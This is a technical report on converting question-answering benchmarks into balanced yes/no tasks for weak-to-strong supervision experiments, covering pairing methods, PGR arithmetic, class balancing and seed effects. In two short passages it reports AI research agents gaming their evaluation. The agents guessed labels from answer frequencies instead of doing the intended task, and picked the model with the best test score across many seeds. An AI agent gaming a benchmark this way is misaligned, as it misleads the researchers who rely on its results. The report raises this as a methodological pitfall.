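# Turning question-answering datasets into balanced yes/no tasks for weak-to-strong experiments

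## Weak-to-strong experiments and the data they need

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a large language model trained on labels from a smaller, less accurate model becomes more accurate than the smaller model. Researchers cannot yet directly test how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, so they study this setup instead, with the small model standing in for the human and the large model for the more capable system. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They got their most encouraging results on existing language benchmarks, which they converted into two-class tasks.

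In a typical rewritten example, which this report calls an item, the model sees a question with one proposed answer and judges whether that answer is correct. The rewriting determines which wrong answers the models see and how often each label occurs, and it affects how much the different parts of the data have in common. Any of these can change the experiment's result.

### The experiment

A weak-to-strong experiment needs two pretrained models of different sizes and a task with known true labels. The small model, called the weak supervisor, trains on some of the true labels and then labels a fresh set of items. The large model, called the strong student, trains on the weak supervisor's labels without access to the true ones. For comparison, a second copy of the large model, called the strong ceiling, trains on true labels. Its accuracy represents how well the large model can do the task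 when the supervision has no errors.

The student is not guaranteed to beat its supervisor. Training rewards it for matching the supervisor's labels, mistakes included, and a student that matched them perfectly would get the supervisor's score. The student, a large model, might do better if it already gained the relevant knowledge in pretraining, because the weak labels would then only have to indicate which task to apply it to. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found support for this by repeating the experiment on hundreds of snapshots saved during the pretraining of two large models. Students built from the earliest snapshots did not beat their supervisors, but students built from later ones did.

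The supervisor usually passes on soft labels, which are class probabilities. For one item it might give a probability of 0.8 to "correct" and 0.2 to "wrong", where a hard label would record only "correct". With two classes a single number is enough. If the supervisor's probability for "correct" is $q$ and the student's is $p$, the usual training loss (cross-entropy) for that item is

$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

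which is smallest when $p = q$. A student that fits soft labels perfectly therefore copies the supervisor's doubts along with its verdicts. The distance of $q$ from 0.5 also gives a simple measure of confidence, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) uses it that way.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues summarize each experiment in one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

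$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 70% of the test items right, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%. The student has closed 10 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 50%. The PGR is 0% when the student only matches its supervisor, 100% when it reaches the ceiling, and negative when it does worse than its supervisor.

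PGR varies widely in real experiments. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used GPT-2 to supervise the much larger Qwen-14B on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The supervisor scored 64.7%, the student 77.9% and the ceiling 93.4%, so the student recovered 13.2 of 28.7 points, or 46%. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the same student and supervisor produced a PGR of only 4%. Adding a confidence loss, a training term that reinforces the student's own predictions, lowered the PGR to −11%, meaning the student scored below its supervisor.

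PGR is a ratio, so it is sensitive to small changes in accuracy when its denominator, the accuracy gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling, is small. When Lang and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with a better supervisor, Qwen-1.8B, the gap on SciQ shrank from 28.7 points to 9.6. One extra point of student accuracy adds about 3.5 points of PGR with the first supervisor and more than 10 with the second. A data flaw that shifts one model's accuracy by a point or two would hardly matter in an ordinary benchmark score, but it can change PGR considerably.

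Similar-looking percentages in other papers may also measure something other than PGR. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports a "recovery" score that starts from the student's accuracy before any fine-tuning, whereas PGR starts from the supervisor's accuracy. In one run, the supervisor scored 43.1%, the student scored 65.1% before fine-tuning and 69.3% after, and the model trained on true labels scored 73.8%. The paper's formula gives 48% for this run, while PGR gives 85%.

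### Why two classes, and what the first experiments found

Burns and colleagues took 22 language datasets covering science questions, reading comprehension, commonsense, ethics, sentiment and more, and converted all of them to two-class tasks. Their appendix describes the conversion without arguing for it, but it has clear practical advantages. Every task can use the same kind of model output, a small two-output classification head that replaces the layer that predicts the next word. Every task also has the same metric, accuracy, and because they balanced the classes in the test sets, random guessing scores 50% on each one. Without the conversion, random guessing would score 25% on a four-option quiz and about 33% on a three-class task, so a median accuracy across the datasets would be hard to interpret.

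The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. On the converted benchmarks, students beat their supervisors almost everywhere. They recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was tiny by comparison, and the largest students often recovered more than half. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR was about 25% under plain training and nearly 80% with the confidence loss. (The paper's introduction gives a rosier figure for plain training, about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervises GPT-4. For the widest gap, the 25% is the safer number to quote.)

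Results were weaker on other tasks. On chess puzzles, where the model had to produce the best move, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, though it could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modeling, where the model had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, PGR was usually about 10%.

The best-known evidence for weak-to-strong generalization rests largely on converted benchmarks. This may reflect a real difference between the tasks, since a large model plausibly learns more in pretraining about school science than about its users' taste in replies. Reward modeling was also a two-class task, so the format alone does not explain the difference. The published plots make it hard to investigate further. They show that PGR varies a lot between datasets, but Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names with numbers in random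 order for confidentiality.

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with named datasets, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The 25 datasets were the original benchmarks plus a few additions. EleutherAI computed PGR from ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so its values are not directly comparable with PGRs based on accuracy. PGR was positive on 21 datasets. On the other four, three ETHICS datasets and OpenBookQA, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999, which left no gap to recover.

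EleutherAI set those four aside as uninformative, but the near-perfect OpenBookQA score from a half-billion-parameter model seems more likely to come from a clue in the converted items than from knowledge of science. OpenBookQA consists of elementary science questions that small models do not normally master. Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the multiple-choice format in their experiments, and the slightly larger Qwen3-0.6B averaged only 61.9% across five benchmarks including OpenBookQA, even after training on true labels, though the models and metrics differ between the two studies.

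Converted benchmarks remain in use. Lang and colleagues built on OpenAI's released code for their 2026 study, which used SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA. The *Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* paper uses SciQ and two sentiment datasets. Other recent work has moved away from converted benchmarks. Yao and colleagues train on pairs of chatbot replies with human or AI preferences, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, built new tasks from chat preferences and from solutions to math and coding problems. Those tasks still have two classes and the results are still reported as PGR, so much of what applies to converted benchmarks also applies to them.

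### The source datasets

How much work a dataset needs depends on its original form. Seventeen of the 22 datasets sort as follows.

| Original form | Datasets | What the conversion involves |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, one correct option | SciQ, CosmosQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, Social IQa, DREAM, QuAIL, PIQA, QuaRTz | Pair the question with individual options and label each pair |
| Several options can be correct | MultiRC, MC-TACO | Pair the question with individual options, allowing for a varying number of correct ones |
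| Yes/no questions | BoolQ | Turn "yes" into 1 and "no" into 0 |
| Three-class inference | ANLI | Merge two of the classes |
| Two classes already | SST-2, CoLA, PAWS, WiC | Renumber the labels if necessary |

The other five are a Twitter sentiment dataset and four parts of ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments whose format differs from part to part.

Multiple-choice sets need the most rewriting. SciQ gives each question one correct answer and three distractors (wrong options), often with a supporting paragraph. For example, pairing a question about what forms when nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolve in rain with the candidate "acid snow" gives an item with label 0. Including the supporting paragraph can turn a test of science recall into a test of reading, and EleutherAI ran the versions with and without it as separate datasets. CosmosQA asks about short everyday narratives, so its items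 also include a passage. HellaSwag has scene openings instead of ordinary questions. In the original task, the model picks the ending that fits, and after conversion it judges one ending at a time.

MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, already labels each candidate answer as true or false, so the question-answer pairs don't have to be constructed. But one question may have a single correct answer and the next may have four, so an experimenter who wants equal numbers of correct and wrong answers for each question has to discard some.

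BoolQ needs no candidate answers because the yes/no answer to each question is the label. Each item consists of a passage and a question. The dataset can still be unbalanced if the question writers favored one answer.

ANLI consists of pairs of statements, and the original task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Burns and colleagues merged "neither" with "contradicts", so the two-class task is to decide only whether the first statement implies the second. If the three original classes were equal in size, the merged class would contain two thirds of the data, and the dataset would then have to be rebalanced.

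SST-2 labels phrases and sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, so it needs almost no conversion. It is useful for comparison because it cannot have problems that come from pairing questions with answers.

### The four parts of the data

After conversion the experimenter divides the items. EleutherAI lists the parts most clearly:

| Part | Labels in use | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Weak half | True | Train the weak supervisor |
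| Strong half | The supervisor's predictions | Train the strong student |
| Validation set | The supervisor's predictions | Decide when to stop training the student |
| Test set | True | Score the supervisor, student and ceiling |

Burns and colleagues split each original dataset in half, keeping items that share a question or premise in the same half. Lang and colleagues do much the same, with at most 20,000 items per task. The supervisor has to label items it did not train on, because it could have partly memorized the true answers to its training items, which would make its labels better than its real ability allows. For the ceiling, the cleanest choice is to train on the strong half with the true labels, since the student and ceiling then train on the same items and only the labels differ.

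The validation set is the easiest part to get wrong. During training, a student often improves at first and then gets worse as it begins to copy its supervisor's errors, so the stopping point matters. Someone who had only weak supervision would have no true labels with which to choose that point, so Burns and colleagues choose it by agreement with the weak labels. They found that using true labels instead raised PGR by about 10 percentage points on the language tasks. An experimenter who leaves true labels in the validation set, perhaps by reusing a benchmark's standard validation file, can get much of that gain by accident. Some studies avoid choosing a stopping point. Yao and colleagues, for example, train for a single pass through the data, which they divide into three parts.

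The test set needs true labels, and all three models must be tested on the same items, or the subtraction in the PGR formula makes no sense. The supervisor's predictions on the test set are also worth saving, because they show how often the student and supervisor agree. Burns and colleagues found that under plain training this agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's own accuracy, which can only happen if the student shares some of the supervisor's mistakes.

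Wen and colleagues add a second test set from different or harder sources to check whether a gain holds outside the data that produced it. This precaution is sensible but limited, because on their math and coding tasks, methods that exploited patterns in the dataset kept their high scores on the second test set.

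## Pairing each question with candidate answers

To turn a multiple-choice question into yes/no items, an experimenter has to choose which answer options to pair with it. The method Burns and colleagues describe in their paper makes several items from each question, but the code they released makes only one. The two methods produce datasets of different sizes from the same benchmark, and only the paper's method creates sibling items (items made from the same question).

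### The all-pairs method

Burns and colleagues pair each question $Q$ with each of its candidate answers $A_1, \dots, A_k$. Each pair $(Q, A_i)$ is one item, labeled 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. To balance the classes, they then keep equal numbers of correct and wrong answers for each question.

Pairing a SciQ question with its candidate answers gives four items, and trimming leaves two, the correct answer and one distractor. The paper does not specify which distractor stays, but the choice is presumably random. PIQA and QuaRTz have only two options per question, so they need no trimming.

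Some datasets, such as MultiRC, have questions with several correct answers. If a question has $c$ correct and $w$ wrong answers, the rule leaves $2\min(c, w)$ items. For example, a question with one correct and four wrong answers gives two items, and one with three correct and two wrong gives four. A question with only correct answers gives none, so it drops out. Questions with an even mix of correct and wrong answers therefore tend to contribute more items than the rest.

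### The one-draw method

The code that Burns and colleagues released makes one item per SciQ question. It sets the label to 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. If the label is 1, the item shows the correct answer, and if it is 0, the item shows one of the three distractors, chosen at random. The code handles CosmosQA the same way, except for a special rule for questions whose correct answer is "None of the above".

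The developers warn in the README that the code "is not well tested" and that its settings differ from the paper's. They add that it gives qualitatively similar results when the models differ greatly in size and the experimenter uses several random seeds. A later study described only as following Burns and colleagues could therefore be using either method. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its SciQ task as a balanced judgment of whether an answer is correct. The study uses 5,000 samples for the weak models, 5,000 for the strong model and the standard test set of 1,000. Those numbers suggest one item per question, since SciQ's test set has 1,000 questions.

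The code builds the text of each item from a short template:

| Dataset | Text the model sees | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Q: [question] A: [answer] | Coin flip |
| CosmosQA | Context: [passage] Question: [question] Answer: [answer] | Coin flip, with the exception above |
| BoolQ | Passage: [passage] Question: [question] | The dataset's own yes/no answer |

The templates contain no task instructions. When Burns and colleagues tested models by prompting alone, they added an instruction to respond with 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A fine-tuned model has to infer the task from the labels. The paper initializes the classification head with the weights the model already uses for the tokens "0" and "1", which helps a little, while the released code initializes the head to zero.

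### One SciQ question in both forms

*Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions* (Welbl, Liu and Gardner, 2017) introduced SciQ and printed its first four training questions. One asks for the least dangerous kind of radioactive decay, and the correct answer is alpha decay. The table shows the four possible items for this question and each one's chance of entering the converted dataset, assuming the all-pairs method picks its distractor at random.

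| Text of the item | Label | All-pairs | One-draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q: What is the least dangerous radioactive decay? A: alpha decay | 1 | Always | 1/2 |
| Q: What is the least dangerous radioactive decay? A: beta decay | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Q: What is the least dangerous radioactive decay? A: gamma decay | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Q: What is the least dangerous radioactive decay? A: zeta decay | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

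The three wrong answers are not equally hard to reject. Physicists don't recognize a "zeta decay", so a model can reject that answer without any knowledge of danger. To reject beta or gamma decay, it has to compare the danger with that of alpha decay. Both methods choose an answer at random, so the difficulty of the converted question depends partly on which answer is chosen.

This unevenness comes from how crowd workers built the dataset. One worker wrote a question and its answer, and a second supplied three distractors with the help of a model trained on real exam questions. The model ranked candidates by how plausible they looked given the question and the correct answer, and the worker could use its suggestions or write others. Welbl and colleagues wanted distractors that fit the question grammatically, belong to the same category as the correct answer and suit the topic. The distractor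 "zeta decay" meets all three conditions but is still easy to rule out.

Another choice is whether to include the supporting paragraph with each question. The one for this question states that alpha decay is the least dangerous kind. That is typical of SciQ, because workers wrote each question from a textbook paragraph and were told to make the answer clear from it. A model given the paragraph can often find the answer by matching words, which probably helps a small model more than a large one and so narrows the gap that PGR measures. The released code leaves the paragraph out. Including it would produce a mixed dataset, since some SciQ questions have no paragraph.

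Passages also make items longer, and the released code drops any item of 1,024 tokens or more. It counts tokens with each model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into the units the model processes. Two tokenizers can give different counts for the same passage, so a very long item might stay in the supervisor's test set but not in the student's. Fixing the list of items once, before running any model, is safer.

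### Size, variety and dependence

The Allen Institute for AI's *Dataset Card for "sciq"* lists 11,679 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test questions. The two methods produce very different numbers of items from these questions. The first column shows how many items the paper's rule would produce without trimming.

| | All four options | All-pairs, trimmed | One-draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per question | 4 | 2 | 1 |
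| Training items | 46,716 | 23,358 | 11,679 |
| Test items | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct answers used in training | 11,679 | 11,679 | about 5,840 |
| Distractors used in training | 35,037 | 11,679 | about 5,840 |

The all-pairs method makes better use of a small dataset, and dataset size can limit an experiment. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a labeling budget between cheap weak labels and expensive true ones. They wanted up to 58,500 items per task, but some of their datasets were too small for the largest budgets. For example, SciQ's training questions could not supply that many items even when each was paired with all four options.

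When the number of items is fixed, however, the one-draw method covers twice as many questions. A training set of 10,000 items contains 10,000 different questions with one-draw and 5,000 with all-pairs. The second item about a question also repeats most of the first item's text, so the model probably learns less from it than it would from a new question.

All-pairs has a different advantage. Each question appears equally often with label 1 and label 0, so a model cannot fit the training labels by memorizing which questions go with which label. With one-draw, it can, because each question has a single label. This memorization won't help on new questions, since the coin flips were independent of the questions, but it can replace more useful learning.

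All-pairs makes items from the same question dependent. If a question has one correct and one wrong item, knowing one label tells you the other. One-draw labels are independent. SciQ has little dependence between different questions, because Welbl and colleagues used each paragraph for only one question.

Wen and colleagues ran into this kind of dependence in their math task. They had AI agents search for better weak-to-strong methods, and the agents discovered that the most frequent answer to a problem was often the correct one. The agents could therefore guess labels by grouping the solutions to each problem and counting how often each answer appeared, without relying on the weak supervisor or on what the student knew. This method requires several solutions per problem, so drawing only one solution per problem would have prevented it.

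Counting doesn't work on SciQ pairs, because each answer appears only once. But a method that processes the whole test set together could find the two items about each question, then give the higher-scoring item the label 1 and the other 0. That would replace the intended task with the easier one of choosing between two answers.

Dependence also affects error bars. Suppose a test set has $n$ questions with two items each, the model's accuracy is $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between getting one item of a pair right and getting the other right. The standard error of the accuracy is then

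$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)(1+\rho)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 questions and 80% accuracy, this standard error is 0.9 percentage points if $\rho = 0$ and 1.1 points if $\rho = 0.5$. A one-draw test set from the same questions has a standard error of 1.3 points. Paired items add some precision, though usually less than the same number of independent items would. The correlation is positive if the model tends to get both items right when it knows the answer and both wrong when it doesn't. It can be negative if, for example, the model accepts both answers to some questions and rejects both answers to others, because it then gets exactly one item of each pair right. The released code computes standard errors as if items were independent, which suits its one-draw SciQ items. Anyone who uses it with pairs should calculate the standard error by question instead.

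### BoolQ and ANLI

The released code keeps BoolQ's own answers as labels, so label 1 means that the answer to the question is yes, whereas in SciQ it means that the candidate answer is correct. Many papers report results on the two datasets side by side, although the tasks require different kinds of judgment. An experimenter could instead pair each BoolQ question with "yes" and "no" as candidate answers. This would double the number of items and balance the classes exactly, but the model would then have to work out the answer and check whether the candidate matches it.

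In ANLI, the conversion changes what label 0 means. Suppose the first statement is that a museum opened in 1990 and moved in 2005. "The museum opened before 2000" follows from this, "The museum has never moved" contradicts it, and "The move attracted more visitors" does neither. Label 0 combines the last two classes, so it covers both false statements and statements that might well be true.

An experimenter could also have merged "neither" with "follows", which would turn the task into spotting contradictions. Small models might find one version much easier than the other, so the PGR could differ even though the sentences were the same. The merged class also contains two kinds of items that may differ in difficulty, so anyone who discards part of it to balance the dataset should report how many of each kind remain.

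### Judging one answer and choosing among several

A person taking a multiple-choice test can compare the options, but after conversion the model has to judge an answer without seeing the alternatives. This changes its accuracy even if its knowledge stays the same, and signal detection theory gives a simple way to calculate by how much.

Suppose that a language model scores each candidate answer by how correct it seems, and that the scores of wrong answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean $d$ and the same standard deviation, so $d$ measures how well the model separates correct answers from wrong ones.

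To judge a single item, the model needs a cutoff. If the classes are balanced, the best cutoff is halfway between the two means, at $d/2$. A correct answer scores above it with probability $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A wrong answer scores below it with the same probability, so

$$\text{single-item accuracy} = \Phi(d/2)$$

To choose between a correct and a wrong answer, the model only has to pick the higher score. If the two scores are independent, their difference has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so

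$$\text{two-way choice accuracy} = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$$

With $k$ options, the correct answer has to outscore all $k-1$ distractors. The probability of that is $\int \varphi(x-d)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$, where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The results for three values of $d$ are:

| $d$ | Judging one item | Choosing between two | Choosing among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 76% | 55% |
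| 2 | 84% | 92% | 82% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% | 96% |

At $d = 1$, a model with the same knowledge scores 69% on converted items and 76% on two-way choices. When $d$ is small, choosing among four options is harder than judging one item because there are more distractors to rule out. At $d = 3$, choosing among four options is easier, even though random guessing would score only 25%.

The format also changes PGR. If the weak supervisor has $d = 1$, the strong student $d = 2$ and the strong ceiling $d = 3$, the student's PGR is 62% with single items, 72% with two-way choices and 67% with four-way choices. A ten-point difference between two studies could therefore come from the format alone. The metric can have the same effect. Under these assumptions, ROC AUC equals two-way choice accuracy, so the AUC-based method in EleutherAI's *weak to strong* would give a PGR of 72% for models whose accuracy-based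 PGR on single items is 62%.

The formulas depend on several assumptions:

- The scores are normal, and correct and wrong answers have equal variance.
- The scores of different answers to one question are independent.
- The model uses the best cutoff.
- The model scores each answer in the same way whether or not it can see the others.

The independence assumption is the most doubtful. A model might give high scores to every answer to an easy-looking question and low scores to every answer to an obscure one. This shift in scores cancels out when the model compares two answers to the same question, but it acts as noise when the model judges them separately. If the shift varies from question to question with variance $\tau^2$, single-item accuracy falls to $\Phi\big(d/(2\sqrt{1+\tau^2})\big)$ and choice accuracy stays the same. With $d = 1$ and $\tau = 1$, single-item accuracy is 64% and choice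 accuracy is 76%, so the gap grows from 7 points to 12.

The last assumption fails if a model reads all the options together, because it can then choose by elimination. It may also find hints by comparing the options. SciQ's distractor model ranks candidates partly by how much they resemble the correct answer, so the correct answer may be the one that the other three resemble most. Showing one answer at a time removes that hint, which is a reason to use the converted format.

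If the test set keeps every answer option for each question, an experimenter can use the same scores to compute both the accuracy on individual question-answer pairs and the accuracy of picking the highest-scoring option. With only one sampled option per question, the experimenter can compute only the accuracy on individual pairs.

### Answers that are only the best available

The formulas also assume that an answer is correct or wrong by itself, but many exam questions ask only for the best option. For example, a question might ask which skin surface produces the most heat when rubbed, with dry, wet, oil-covered and lotion-covered palms as the options. Dry palms is clearly the best of the four. As a single item, however, "dry palms" has no obvious label, because a rougher or drier surface might produce more heat. The model has to guess whether the answer is better than the other options,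 which it cannot see.

The question about radioactive decay also asks for an extreme, but a well-informed reader knows the kinds of decay and can supply the missing alternatives. SciQ suits the conversion better than many datasets because its question writers had instructions to avoid ambiguity and to write questions that need no further context. In HellaSwag, a wrong ending to a scene may be possible but less likely than the right one.

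The problem is clearest in preference data, because a person who prefers one chatbot reply to another has not said that either is good. For reward modeling, Burns and colleagues kept the comparison. Their model scores both replies to a dialogue, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted preference. Their released code, however, converts a public preference dataset from Anthropic by keeping one reply from each pair, chosen by coin flip, and the model has to say whether it was the preferred one. A mediocre reply gets label 1 if the discarded reply was worse, and a good reply gets label 0 if the discarded one was better, so even a model with perfect judgment of quality would make mistakes on these items.

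Such items lower the strong ceiling as well as the student's score, so they don't necessarily reduce PGR. But they make PGR harder to interpret, because the ceiling model may partly learn from the true labels how strong the unseen alternatives tend to be. Experimenters can estimate the size of the problem by showing knowledgeable people a sample of single items and counting how often they disagree with the labels.

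### What the random seed changes

Researchers usually repeat an experiment with several random seeds, the numbers that initialize a program's random choices, and use the spread of the results as an error bar. In the released code, most of that spread comes from how the seed changes the data, though readers tend to attribute it to randomness in training. By default, the seed affects only the order of the items, their random split into halves and, on SciQ and CosmosQA, which answers appear. Training uses no dropout (the random switching-off of parts of a network) unless the user turns it on, and the classification head always starts at zero.

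Changing the seed changes most SciQ items. Two seeds give the same item if both select the correct answer (probability 1/4) or the same distractor (probability 1/12). So only a third of the questions produce the same item under both seeds, and half of all questions change their label. The code also redraws the test set, so about 667 of its 1,000 items differ from one seed to the next. BoolQ is an exception because its text and labels involve no random choice.

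Differences between methods can be small compared with such changes. Lang and colleagues, who used this code, proposed a method that uses weak labels only where the student seems to need them. With GPT-2 as the supervisor on SciQ, it reached a PGR of 64.8%, against 61.0% for the confidence loss. The supervisor was 28.7 points below the ceiling, so the improvement is 1.1 points of accuracy, or 11 items in a test set of 1,000. If the students trained with the two methods disagreed on a tenth of the test items, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy would be about 1 point. The method's advantage on BoolQ was much larger, with a PGR of 14.9% against −10.8%, and is harder to attribute to chance.

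Redrawing the test set does less harm if the experimenter compares models only within a seed, because an easy draw tends to raise the student's, supervisor's and ceiling's accuracies together. The main plotting notebook in the released code instead compares the student's accuracy from one seed with the supervisor's and ceiling's accuracies averaged over all seeds. An easy test set then raises that seed's PGR, which widens the spread between seeds. An earlier notebook in the same code uses the better method of calculating PGR within each run.

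Separating the sources of variation usually makes the results clearer. The experimenter can build the items once with one seed, save them, and use other seeds for the split and the training order. Repeating the whole procedure with a few new sets of items then shows how much the result depends on which answers happened to appear. Mallen and Belrose report standard deviations over three seeds for most of their experiments. For their basic method, these fall from 3 points of accuracy at small labeling budgets to 1 point at the largest. These error bars are much more useful if the reader knows whether the items stayed the same across seeds.

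Redrawing items also makes it easier to select a lucky result. The agents in Wen and colleagues' study sometimes tried many seeds, kept the model with the best test score and used it to train the next one. With the released code, someone who did the same on SciQ would select for an easy test set as well as a good model.

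## Balancing the two classes

If an experimenter pairs a four-option question with each option and keeps all four pairs, three quarters of the items have the label 0 ("wrong"). A model that answers "wrong" every time then scores 75%, which is higher than the 64.7% scored by the GPT-2 supervisor that Lang and colleagues trained for SciQ.

Imbalance also narrows the accuracy gap on which PGR depends. The three models from the signal detection example have $d$ equal to 1, 2 and 3. If each uses the best cutoff for its data, they score 69%, 84% and 93% on balanced items, so the supervisor is 24 points below the ceiling. With three wrong answers for every correct one, they score 78%, 87% and 94%, and the gap is 17 points. PGR falls from 62% to 57%, although the models' knowledge is the same.

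### Three ways to balance

Suppose an experimenter starts with 1,000 four-option questions, which give 4,000 possible pairs.

One remedy is to keep equal numbers of correct and wrong answers for each question, as in the all-pairs method. This leaves 2,000 items and discards 2,000 of the 3,000 wrong answers.

Another way is to flip a coin for each question to decide whether to keep the correct answer or one distractor, as in the one-draw method. This gives 1,000 items, about half of them positive (label 1), and leaves out about 500 correct answers and 2,500 distractors.

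A third method is to pool all the items and randomly delete some from the larger class. Burns and colleagues do this when one class makes up more than 55% of a dataset, and they delete until the classes are equal. With the 4,000 pairs, this would delete 2,000 wrong answers and leave 1,000 items in each class. But the number of wrong answers left would vary by question. About 300 questions would have none, 440 would have one, and 260 would have two or three.

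| Method | Items | Positive | Negative | Pairs left out | Best score from memorizing one answer per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 4,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 75% |
| Equal numbers per question | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Coin flip per question | 1,000 | about 500 | about 500 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Random removal | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | about 65% |

The last column describes a model that ignores the candidate answers and memorizes the more common label for each question. This helps on new questions only if something about a question, such as its topic, predicts the label.

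In practice the 55% rule applies to datasets like BoolQ and ANLI, since multiple-choice sets already have equal classes after the per-question step. The number of items deleted depends on how unbalanced the data is. If ANLI's three original classes were equal in size, the experimenter would delete a third of the dataset. The number deleted also jumps at the threshold. The experimenter would delete nothing from a training set of 10,000 items with 5,400 in one class, but would delete 1,200 items if that class had 5,600.

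### What each method guarantees

Keeping equal numbers of correct and wrong items for each question gives the strongest guarantee. A rule that uses only the question must give the same label to every item made from it, so it gets exactly half of them right. This holds for every question, so the rule's total score is exactly 50%. The guarantee covers any feature of the question, including its length, topic, wording and passage, but not clues in the candidate answers, which balancing leaves in place.

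The guarantee also depends on keeping each question's items together. If a length filter removes one item of a pair, or the experimenter randomly samples items instead of questions, some questions will again have more items of one class. It is worth checking the balance after all filtering and sampling.

A coin flip gives a weaker guarantee. The label is independent of the question, so a question-only rule scores 50% on average over many draws, but the score in any one dataset varies. With $n$ items, the share of positives has a standard deviation of

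$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is 0.7 points for 5,000 items, 1.6 for 1,000 and 3.5 for 200. The original training script in the code that Burns and colleagues released uses 200 test items by default. In about one such test set in seven, one of the classes would exceed 55%.

This imbalance usually has little effect on a real model's score. If a student is right on 70% of positives and 90% of negatives, a test set with 53.5% positives instead of 50% lowers its measured accuracy by only 0.7 points. The standard error on 200 items, at 80% accuracy, is 2.8 points, and a larger test set reduces both errors.

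CosmosQA is different because its imbalance doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. When the correct answer is "None of the above", the released code always shows a wrong option and sets the label to 0. If a tenth of the questions had that answer, only 45% of the items would be positive. A model could also gain accuracy by learning to recognize questions that the passage doesn't answer, since their label would always be 0.

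Randomly removing items from the larger class makes the totals equal, but the topic can still predict the answer. Suppose a yes/no dataset has 1,000 questions about sport and 1,000 about law, and the answer is yes for 800 of the sport questions and 400 of the law questions. Deleting a third of the 1,200 yes items at random leaves 800 items in each class. Sport now has about 533 yes and 200 no, while law has about 267 yes and 600 no. A rule that answers yes for sport and no for law is right 71% of the time, compared with 70% before balancing.

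Balancing within each topic fixes this, but it leaves 1,200 items instead of 1,600, and the experimenter has to know which topics matter. BoolQ has only one item per question, so it can't be balanced within each question unless the experimenter adds "yes" and "no" as candidate answers.

With class weights, the experimenter keeps all four pairs for each question and counts the correct one three times as heavily in the training loss and in the score. A rule that looks only at the question then gets exactly half of the total weight right, as it does when each question has equal numbers of correct and incorrect pairs. *Balancing the Scales* (2025), a theoretical paper on imbalanced data, lists class weights among the existing remedies. It criticizes resampling for discarding information about the larger class and changing the distribution the model learns from. For SciQ, the lost information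 is probably modest, since the extra pairs repeat the same questions with other distractors. Weighting would also double the number of items to process.

### The confidence loss

Class balance matters during training too, because the confidence loss relies on it. Let $f(x)$ be the student's probability that item $x$ is positive, and $f_w(x)$ the supervisor's. The loss that Burns and colleagues use is

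$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

where CE is cross-entropy and $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own verdict, equal to 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The first term trains the student to match its supervisor. The second trains it to be more certain of what it already predicts. The weight $\alpha$ climbs from 0 over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

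The two terms together amount to ordinary training on a mixed label:

$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f_t(x)$$

Suppose the supervisor gives an item a probability of 0.1, the student gives it 0.8, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If 0.8 is above the threshold, the mixed label is $0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55$. Training toward this label lowers the student's probability but keeps it above 0.5, despite the supervisor's strong prediction that the answer is wrong. When $\alpha$ is at least 0.5, the mixed label can't fall on the opposite side of 0.5 from the student's thresholded prediction. The weak label affects only the mixed label's distance from 0.5, so the position of the threshold matters a great deal.

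Burns and colleagues set the threshold separately for each batch, the group of items that the model processes before each update, so that exactly half of the batch lies above it. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would be simpler, but a student could then satisfy the confidence term by answering "wrong" to everything with complete certainty. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* attributes the benefit of this term to lower entropy, or uncertainty, in the student's predictions. But a constant, fully certain answer also has zero entropy, so low entropy alone cannot be the goal. Requiring half of each batch to count as positive rules out that answer.

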